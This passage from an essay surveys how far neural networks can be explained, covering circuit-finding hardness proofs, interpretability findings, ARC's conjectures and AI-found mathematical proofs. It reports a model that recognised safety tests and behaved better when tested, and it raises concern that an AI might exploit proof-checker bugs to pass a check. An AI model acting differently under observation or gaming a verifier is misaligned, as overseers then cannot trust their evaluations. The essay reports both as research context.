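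More modest questions are tractable. Researchers can quickly find the neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another, because they can test neurons one at a time. They can also check whether an output stays the same when any few neurons are removed from a chosen group. The computation this takes grows exponentially only with the size of the group. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, however large the network is.

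Researchers can also find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour for a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break that behaviour. Suppose the full network produces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't. If a researcher removes neurons in a fixed order, the behaviour must break at some step, and repeatedly halving the range finds such a step in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit may still include hundreds of thousands of neurons that don't contribute to the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method, which deletes one component at a time, finds roughly this kind of circuit, and that this explains why the circuits researchers find are often larger than necessary and fail on new inputs.

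Deleting one component at a time can miss a much smaller circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy network in which three components together reproduce the output. If any one of them is removed, the remaining two no longer reproduce it, but removing a particular two leaves a single component that does.

Hadad and colleagues also measured how much computation a guarantee takes. They searched small image-recognition networks for circuits in two ways. One tested each candidate circuit on sample images, and the other used verification software to prove that the circuit stayed close to the full network on every slightly altered version of those images.

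| Images | Sampling: time | Sampling: circuits that stay faithful | With proof: time | With proof: circuits that stay faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 50 min | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 10 min | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 17 min | 100% |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 3 min | 100% |

The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger than those without, so small, faithful circuits did exist. But proof took thousands of times longer, and current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models. The proofs also guarantee agreement only for small alterations to chosen images, not on every input.

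### Models that look simple

A bank that avoids a network's tangled interior by combining a few simple models can still find explanations hard to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the smallest change that flips a decision is NP-complete even when only two linear models vote on it. For example, if one model requires a total of at least 1,000 and the other a total of at most 1,000, flipping the decision means finding amounts that add up to exactly 1,000. This problem is hard only when the amounts have a great many digits, so the result is less worrying for two models with short parameters.

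An ensemble of decision trees takes less computation to explain if it has few trees. A method can check every combination of one end point from each tree. Three trees with 1,000 end points each have a billion combinations, while a hundred trees with eight end points each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A few deep trees are therefore easier for a computer to explain than many shallow ones, though a person who had to read them might well find the shallow ones easier to follow.

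People who want transparency also favour additive models, which apply a separate function to each input and add up the results, so the totals involve no interactions between inputs. According to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), the computation needed to explain one depends on what values the inputs can take. If each input has only a few possible values, a computer can list them all and quickly find the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason. If an input can be any number in a wide range and its function is a neural network, both tasks become intractable, because even finding the highest value that one function reaches may be hard.

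They also find that the difficulty of computing *Shapley values*, a common way of dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, depends on the type of output. For an additive model whose inputs can each take only a few values, Shapley values are easy to compute when the output is a score, but #P-complete when it is a yes or no based on that score. So the bank could quickly calculate how much each input contributed to a borrower's risk score, but perhaps not how much each contributed to the refusal that followed.

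Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found cases where global explanations take less computation to find than local ones, the reverse of what happens for circuits. Suppose a model approves anyone with savings or a steady job, and half of all applicants have each, independently. One applicant has a job but no savings. Her chance of approval is 75 per cent if we know nothing about her, 50 per cent if we know only that she has no savings, and 100 per cent if we also know that she has a job. Adding a fact about her can therefore make a partial explanation worse, which makes it hard to search for a good one step by step.

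Averaged over all applicants, knowing that two applicants match on one more input never makes the model less likely to treat them alike. If we know nothing about two random applicants, the model treats them alike 62.5 per cent of the time, and if they match on savings, 75 per cent. A computer can therefore start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time, keeping the average high enough, until no more can be dropped. Bassan and colleagues prove that this is possible in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, if the average is over a fixed dataset. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard. But because their global explanation is an average over a dataset, it can't rule out a rare disaster.

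### From the worst case to a real network

A hardness proof shows that every fast method for finding explanations fails on some networks, but the networks in these proofs were built to encode a hard problem. A network that learned to approve loans from past records may not contain such a problem. The proofs also describe how the computation needed grows across a whole class of models, while the bank has a single model of fixed size.

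People often solve NP-complete problems in practice. Finding a solution to a logical formula is NP-complete in general, but programs called SAT solvers often do it for formulas with millions of variables, because formulas from engineering tend to have structure that the solvers can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues show that the local circuit problems can be translated into logical formulas. Hadad and colleagues' search for the smallest circuits also includes an NP-complete step, which existing solvers can often complete.

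Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume that they are easy cases, and that experiments so far suggest they aren't. For example, different methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour. This is some evidence that the problem is hard, but poor methods would also disagree on an easy problem. It seems that nobody knows how hard typical trained networks are to explain. The proofs rule out a method that explains every network with little computation, but they leave open whether one would work on the networks people use.

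Physics has intractable questions as well. In disordered magnets called spin glasses, each atom's preferred direction depends on its neighbours', and finding the arrangement with the lowest energy is NP-hard in general. Physicists know the rule for the energy and can say a good deal about how such magnets behave, and they don't conclude that magnetism is beyond human understanding. So a system can be comprehensible even if exponential computation time makes a particular question about it infeasible to answer. It still matters a great deal to an overseer whether that question is the one about ruinous loans.

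### Processes that nobody can outrun

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram makes a broader argument. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if running it is the quickest way to find out what it will do. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram (2024) argues that training finds such processes and that we can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of what a trained system does.

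The argument rests on experiments with very simple systems. Each starts with a row of cells, one of them black, and produces further rows by applying one of two rules at each position. Wolfram's program repeatedly changed the rule at one random position and kept the change if it didn't make the result worse. One goal was a pattern that lasted exactly 50 steps. A person can achieve this by placing the second rule at a single well-chosen position, but the program usually arrived at a tangled arrangement that happened to work. Wolfram compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, with no deeper reason for its pattern.

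The experiments show that training can miss a simple solution, but not that the complicated solutions it finds are irreducible. Wolfram infers that largely from how complicated they look. Yet the results of repeatedly applying the population formula 4*x*(1 − *x*) looked just as complicated until a change of variable showed that each round doubles an angle.

Irreducibility also limits prediction more than understanding. A physicist can explain why a pendulum hanging from another pendulum swings chaotically, but can't say where it will be in a minute without simulating it. Predicting a single output of a trained network is hardly a problem, because running the network often takes a fraction of a second. The limit becomes serious when an overseer asks general questions about the network, because a general answer has to be some kind of shortcut.

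Even then, the shortcut need not preserve every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied the same sort of cell patterns by grouping cells into blocks and looking for a simpler rule that the blocks would follow. They found that irreducible processes can be predictable at this coarser level, and sometimes even reducible. *Prediction* (2010) singles out one of their successes, rule 110, which can carry out any computation given the right starting row.

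Wolfram also allows for this. He holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, and that the laws of nature people have discovered come from such pockets. But he doubts that the pockets in a trained network will match what people want to know about it. For example, smooth curves already describe how a network's average error falls during training, but they don't show how it decides on a loan. Finding a useful way to group the parts is itself a research problem, and a grouping that perfectly captured a lending model's usual behaviour could still miss a rare loan that causes ruinous losses.

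## What has been found inside trained networks?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedures a trained network uses internally. Their clearest successes come from small networks that learned a task people already understand, because they can check a proposed explanation against known answers.

### Addition on a clock

On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine is two, because the count starts again after twelve. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do these sums (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained it, with its roughly 227,000 parameters, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and their answers.

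The network soon memorised the sums it had seen but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started getting nearly all of those right too.

The network had learned a procedure that converts numbers into angles, like a dial that turns 14/113 of a full circle for each unit. The number 100 turns it twelve full circles and 44/113 of another, and 50 turns it six full circles and 22/113 of another. Together they leave the dial at 66/113, the same place 37 would leave it. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because full circles don't change where the dial points.

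The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and adds two angles x and y using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

To score a possible answer, the network in effect turns the dial back by that answer's angle and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. For the right answer, the remaining angle is zero, so the cosine is 1.

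With only one dial, a wrong answer could score almost as well as the right one. On a dial that turns 14/113 of a circle per unit, an answer that is 8 too high is off by 112/113 of a circle, which is almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses five dials, which turn 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a circle per unit. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high about 1.4.

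Several checks support this account. The ten sines and cosines of the five dials reproduce the network's final stage with an error of under 0.55 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, its error on new sums fell by about four-fifths. Removing the five dials reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. The last two results are the most convincing, because a pattern that researchers only observe in the parameters might not affect the answers.

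"It adds modulo 113" is already a short and almost perfectly faithful global explanation of the finished network, and anyone could have guessed it from the training data. The researchers worked out the procedure the network uses to do the addition. A lending model has no such known rule to start from, so this success doesn't show that researchers could find one.

The network's size did not determine how simply it could be described. It had the same number of parameters when it had only memorised its training data as it did at the end, but the best description of what it had learned changed from a list of about 3,830 answers to a formula with five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also reduced some of the network's training-opacity by following this change. The formula grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and the sudden improvement came when training removed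 those answers.

Networks that multiply modulo a prime number looked much harder to explain, because they seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent complexity to how earlier researchers labeled the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Once researchers label the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding angles.

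### A puzzle with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has published *AlgZoo* (2026), a set of much smaller networks that researchers have mostly been unable to explain. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has mostly studied a family of them that read a list of numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second largest.

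| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC's unusual standard is that an explanation must yield an estimate of the model's accuracy, deduced from its parameters without running it on examples. ARC judges the estimate in two ways. One is to check whether it is at least as close to the truth as an estimate made by running the model on random lists, using the same amount of computation. For the 10-parameter model, the deduced estimate is far better. A handful of operations gave the error rate of 1 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to find.

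The other test, *surprise accounting*, measures how much luck the explanation leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to go either way counts as one bit of surprise. To explain the 10-parameter model, ARC checked 14 such facts about the signs and sizes of its parameters and made 4 comparisons between quantities derived from them. It also found two pairs of quantities that were equal to within about 1 part in 2,000, which added 22 bits, for a total of 40. ARC counts a model as fully understood when this total is no larger than the amount of selection training did to reach the parameters, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

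This rules out explanations that just go through every case. The number of cases grows exponentially with the network's depth, so the list of checks would soon contain more bits than the parameters. Erasmus and colleagues' deduction with 11 million premises is correct, but it would presumably fail for a similar reason, because it takes every parameter as given.

In the 432-parameter model, ARC has worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number up to the step before last, and another records how much the next number exceeded it. The other three compare the latest number with the largest so far, two of them leaving out one recent entry. Leaving out an entry helps identify the second-largest number. In the list 3, 8, 5, for example, the maximum without the 8 is 5. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, but it needs 22 neurons.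 The trained model's remaining 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected, and ARC couldn't match most of the model's neurons to those in the hand-built network. Knowing a good way to do the task therefore hasn't shown how the trained network does it.

Outsiders who took up ARC's challenge have since described more of the network. For example, they found that it becomes perfectly accurate if every number except the largest two is set to zero. But they had not finished using such descriptions to estimate its accuracy, and at the end of August *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, by ARC's Hilton (2026), still presented these models as uninterpreted.

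The network that adds has over 500 times as many parameters as ARC's model, yet researchers understand it much better. This is partly because the two were held to different standards. Nanda and colleagues didn't attempt surprise accounting, and by a looser standard ARC's model is partly explained too. But different standards don't account for the whole gap, since one rule covers all 12,769 sums and nobody has found a comparable rule for the other 11 neurons in ARC's model. Parameter count seems to be a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

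ARC points out that language models can easily do these small tasks, so fully understanding a language model practically requires first being able to explain models like these. That seems right for full understanding, but it is less clear for the kind physicists have of a gas, which they gained without following individual molecules.

### Is there a temperature for networks?

Heating a sealed tin of air from 20°C to 313°C doubles the pressure inside. The ideal gas law gives this result from the temperature alone, because pressure in a fixed volume is proportional to temperature measured from absolute zero, which rises from 293 to 586 degrees. People would like to describe a large network in a similar way, with a few quantities that predict most of what it does.

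Lillicrap and Kording object that learned weights, unlike atoms, aren't interchangeable. This is a good objection to summaries that work by averaging, but not all summaries do. An animal's cells aren't interchangeable either, since a heart cell can't do a liver cell's job, yet biologists explain animals with a manageable number of organs, tissues and cell types. Biology may be the better comparison for networks. A network would be understandable in this way if its parts had jobs that people can describe and interacted in few enough ways for people to work out what they do together. The second condition matters because even a clear list of parts doesn't explain how a machine works.

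### Tracing a single answer

The obvious parts to examine are *neurons*, the network's individual computing units, each of which outputs one number. For years they seemed unsuitable because many of them, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes, respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept across several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network to re-express the first one's activity in terms of *features*. There are more features than neurons, but only a few are active at a time.

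*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) links these features into circuits by drawing an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. Arrows in the graph show how much each active feature contributed to others and to the answer. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". The researchers could also answer a "what if" question about the model, as physicists can about their theories. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

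The same paper has an example similar to the network with dials. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the total and another to work out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Combining the two gives 95. But when someone asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as children learn at school, which was a less accurate account of the procedure than the graph.

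The researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The features also reproduce the original network imperfectly. In a small research model, the version built from features chose the same next word as the original for only about half of a varied set of prompts. The graphs cover the difference with error terms, which nobody can interpret. Even a successful graph explains the model's response to only one prompt, so a bank with graphs for a million loan decisions would still have to find out what they had in common.

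### Models that are built to be read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the parameters to be zero. As few as 1 in 1,000 were nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task.

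One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark. A later component uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began, and copies the second neuron's value to the end. Averaged across the tasks, the circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

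Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list, and uses only 7 nodes and 4 connections. It counts opening brackets by taking an average over all the text so far. The same number of brackets produces a smaller average in a longer text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. This is strong evidence that they understood the circuit, because they used it to predict the model's behavior on inputs they had not tried. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

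Gao and colleagues took about a day to interpret a circuit by hand. At that rate, a thousand researchers working 220 days a year could get through a million circuits in less than five years, an effort on the scale of a large physics experiment. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Nobody knows whether a loan decision would divide into circuits of this kind.

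Sparse models are also less capable. Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. These models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers don't expect them to match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining parameters in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary networks.

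These models are easier to explain because their parts interact less. That supports the view that interactions cause much of a network's opacity, and it suggests that engineers have some control over how opaque a model is. This finding doesn't yet help much with existing networks. Gao and colleagues have trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones to act as readable stand-ins, but their results are preliminary.

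### How many jobs does a neuron have?

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) re-examines evidence for superposition that he had helped to collect. For example, the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

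Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one 32-billion-parameter language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent aren't yet understood. Many neurons that seem to mix different jobs can be explained by how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

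In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even on a generous measure. Better tools and newer models account for some of the increase since then, but so may the way researchers define a neuron's job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone could call that one job or three, and a vague enough description would give any neuron a single job. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices.

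A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a model with 35 billion parameters. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time. This test was undemanding, because the comparison was with random text, and it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. A more impressive result is that the descriptions made it possible to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words).

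Other groups have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as circuits made of learned features. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

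Shone and Dunlap also examined how models store facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a fact isn't stored in a single place. But the neurons involved mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, which suggests that a network's knowledge is badly organised but not indecipherable.

These findings are strong evidence that a large network has parts that people can describe. They are weaker evidence on whether people can understand how the parts work together. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neurons in the parts of the model they studied, chosen separately for each token, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. That still leaves 320 active neurons per layer, and so thousands across the model. Five thousand active neurons would form about 12.5 million pairs, any of which might interact.

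inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In one family, Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed went up about twentyfold. The largest Gemma 3 model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, so the number of active parts grows more slowly than the model does, but it does grow.

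Other researchers doubt the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models. The figures of 90 and 0.01 per cent can both be roughly right, because someone could name nine tenths of the components in an airliner without knowing what keeps it in the air.

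Cammarata's results with image-recognition networks are harder to dismiss as a matter of definition. Researchers had found almost nothing they could interpret in the last layer of the network with the cat-and-car neuron. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change to its size or training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found all of them broadly readable. As with AlgZoo, a network's size was a poor predictor of how well people could understand it.

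### Circuits that change with the examples

An explanation that works on the examples researchers used may fail on others. Shone and Dunlap say researchers abandoned neurons partly because of a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that the same neuron in a language model could seem to stand for different concepts in different collections of sentences. Gao and colleagues found that even in the sparse models, only some of a circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that one parameter can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

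Hadad and colleagues' tests with slightly altered images showed how serious this problem can be. An overseer should therefore be wary of any circuit that researchers have checked only on the kind of example they used to find it. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists is a better kind of evidence.

Circuits can also differ between networks that do the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which changing the training settings or the type of network led to different circuits for adding numbers on a clock. If that happens with a bank's lending model, an explanation of last year's version may not apply to this year's. But the paper argues that all these circuits carry out one abstract procedure. If so, earlier studies disagreed because they described the networks in too much detail, and a higher-level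 description would apply to all of them.

### Settling for less than the whole

Some of the people who know these methods best have stopped trying to explain whole networks. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, is now at Google DeepMind, where his team has turned from complete reverse engineering to problems where partial understanding is enough (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025).

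Some researchers have been disappointed by the field's progress. To find features in a network, researchers train a second network, but it still reproduces the original with significant errors, which show no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts compensate, so the experiment can mislead them about what that part did. Modern AI agents also produce long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single pass through the network.

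*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example of what partial understanding can do. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour unexpectedly found none, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on just one pair of prompts, without a full account of how the model recognised a test.

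Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that its main aim used to be a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, but that over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. The team changed largely out of urgency, because more of models' reasoning happens without being written down and there have been real incidents to investigate.

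Urgency is weak evidence about whether a full explanation is possible, since people also stop basic research during a war. The Google DeepMind team's disappointment is better evidence, because it comes from years of attempts. But the team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. Its announcement also came before the 2026 work on neurons, some of which challenges the theory of superposition that the team listed among its obstacles. Physicists who already had the right equations tried for about thirty years to explain superconductivity before they succeeded, and mechanistic interpretability has existed for less time than that.

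### Must there be an explanation?

These attempts all assume that there is something to find. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) defend this assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to their Explanatory View Hypothesis, neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The network that adds, for example, did well on new sums only once it had a procedure that worked for all of them, and that procedure was in its parameters before anyone looked for it.

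A counterexample would be a network that does well on new cases but has no inner procedure that anyone could understand. It would be hard to recognise, because attempts to explain a network would also fail if people just hadn't found the right notation, as with multiplication. Indirect evidence could still count against the hypothesis, for example if researchers kept finding explanations that matched a network's outputs but failed whenever they altered its intermediate steps. Small models are the best place to look for this evidence, because they have so few parts to examine. If the 432-parameter model still had no explanation after decades of work with much better tools, the hypothesis would look doubtful.

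ARC has a more precise conjecture. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, e raised to the power π√163 differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth. Number theorists can explain this apparent coincidence.

In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC's Eric Neyman turns this idea into a claim about programs that scramble strings of 0s and 1s without sending any two to the same string. About a million 30-digit strings end in ten zeros, and a typical scrambling program would send roughly a thousand of those to strings that also end in ten zeros. If a program sends none of the million there, that is an enormous coincidence, because the chance of a random scrambling doing so is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

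The conjecture is that there is a reason whenever this happens. More exactly, there is a fast checking procedure that accepts every program with the property when given a fairly short piece of advice about that program. For at least 99 per cent of random programs, no such advice would make the procedure accept. The advice only has to separate the program from nearly all those without the property, not prove that the program has it. Trained networks are similar. One model finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time, and that accuracy calls for a reason.

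To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that, for every checking procedure, some programs have the property but lack such advice. This would be extremely difficult because it would also prove that P and NP are different. The property is a claim about every string, so it belongs to the class coNP. If all true claims in coNP had short proofs, those proofs could serve as the advice and the conjecture would hold. For now, people can only look for programs that have the property for no apparent reason.

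ARC's other conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is closer to practice. ARC conjectures, roughly, that given suitable advice, some deductive method can estimate a quantity such as a model's accuracy at least as well as random sampling can, however much computation is allowed. A kind of network on which sampling always gives better estimates would refute this, and ARC offers the 432-parameter model as an open challenge. A method more accurate than sampling would be valuable to the bank that worries about a rare ruinous loan.

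Even if both conjectures are true, people might not understand large networks any better. The conjectures imply that a reason exists, but not that anyone can find it with realistic resources, and the hardness proofs for finding circuits are some cause for concern. The reason could also be too long or strange for a person to follow. ARC wants an algorithm to produce these estimates automatically, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The bank might then learn how often its model makes ruinous loans from a calculation that is as opaque as the model.

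## Do people understand hard theories in a way they cannot understand networks?

Since the 1970s, mathematicians have relied on calculations that nobody can follow. This began when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to fill in any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour.

The proof supposes that some maps need a fifth colour and considers the smallest of them. That map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, someone could remove the country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that none of its neighbours has. Appel and Haken showed that the map would have to contain at least one of 1,834 more complicated arrangements, and their program ruled out each one in a similar way. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational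 Opacity* recounts that the computer ran for over a month. Nobody has yet found a proof that people can check without a computer.

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematical knowledge is. Earlier proofs were *surveyable*, meaning a mathematician could check the whole argument. Nobody can survey this one, so belief in the theorem depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true results. Only experience can support that premise, just as it supports trust in a thermometer. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians do know the theorem, but in the way scientists know the result of an experiment.

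Another philosopher, Tyler Burge, disagreed. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof reasons from what she remembers proving that morning, without adding a premise about how reliable her memory is. Burge thought that Appel and Haken's program extended their reasoning in the same way, because it did what they would have done themselves and they could say at any moment which arrangement it was checking and how. He contrasted this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good track record might justify believing the genius, but it wouldn't let anyone share the genius's reasoning.

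*Apriori Knowledge* compares neural networks to the genius. A network that had learned to recognise four-colourable maps from examples might get all 1,834 cases right in a minute, and nobody would know what method it had used. People understand how Appel and Haken's program works even though they can't follow its whole run, but they can follow any run of a network and still not know its method. This difference seems more important here than the dispute about whether the theorem is experimental knowledge. But the proof also provides limited understanding, because it shows that four colours are enough by ruling out 1,834 cases without giving one reason that covers them all.

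### A theorem that no one person understood

Even without a computer, mathematicians produced a proof too long for one person to understand, the classification of finite simple groups. A *group* is a set of operations, such as the turns and flips of a square, that people can combine and undo. All other finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof over several decades. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that it runs to tens of thousands of pages and that no human had fully understood it.

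In November 2026, the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI had translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In the process, the AI found 96 errors in 47 published papers. Readers had missed these errors for years, so the papers were less reliable line by line than they looked. But the errors were all minor and correctable, which suggests that the mathematicians had understood the argument well enough that a slip in one step did not lead them to a false conclusion.

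The parable about the lending model is therefore right that "we understand it" often means that a large group of specialists does. But the specialists could divide the work only because each part of the proof ended in a theorem that the others could use without reading the argument for it. To understand a network this way, a group would need to divide it into parts and state what each one does, and each statement would have to stay true whatever the other parts were doing. The single-purpose neurons that researchers have recently described are a start, but listing what neurons respond to falls far short of proving statements like these.

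### Seventeen million lines

The proofs that AI found in 2026 are a harder test, because at first nobody understood even the parts. One of them, by OpenAI's models, proved the local smoothing conjecture from 1991. Waves can sometimes focus very sharply, and the conjecture limits how much they do so at a typical moment. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation. Alongside the Lean code, OpenAI published a written proof that mathematicians could read.

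On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula can't be off by more than about 550 there, and that this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and had not mastered large parts of the mathematics himself. He released only Lean code, about 17 million lines of it.

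A day later, mathematicians knew that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. The proof used the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved that statement rather than a similar one. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

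Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had just created a checker that comes with a proof, relative to the standard axioms of set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the day of the release, that this checker accepted Alpöge's proof.

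The proof was hard to understand. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained a comment, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge said a written version ran to 60,000 pages, after first claiming more than 250,000 as a joke. At a minute a line, one person would need about 145 working years to read the code.

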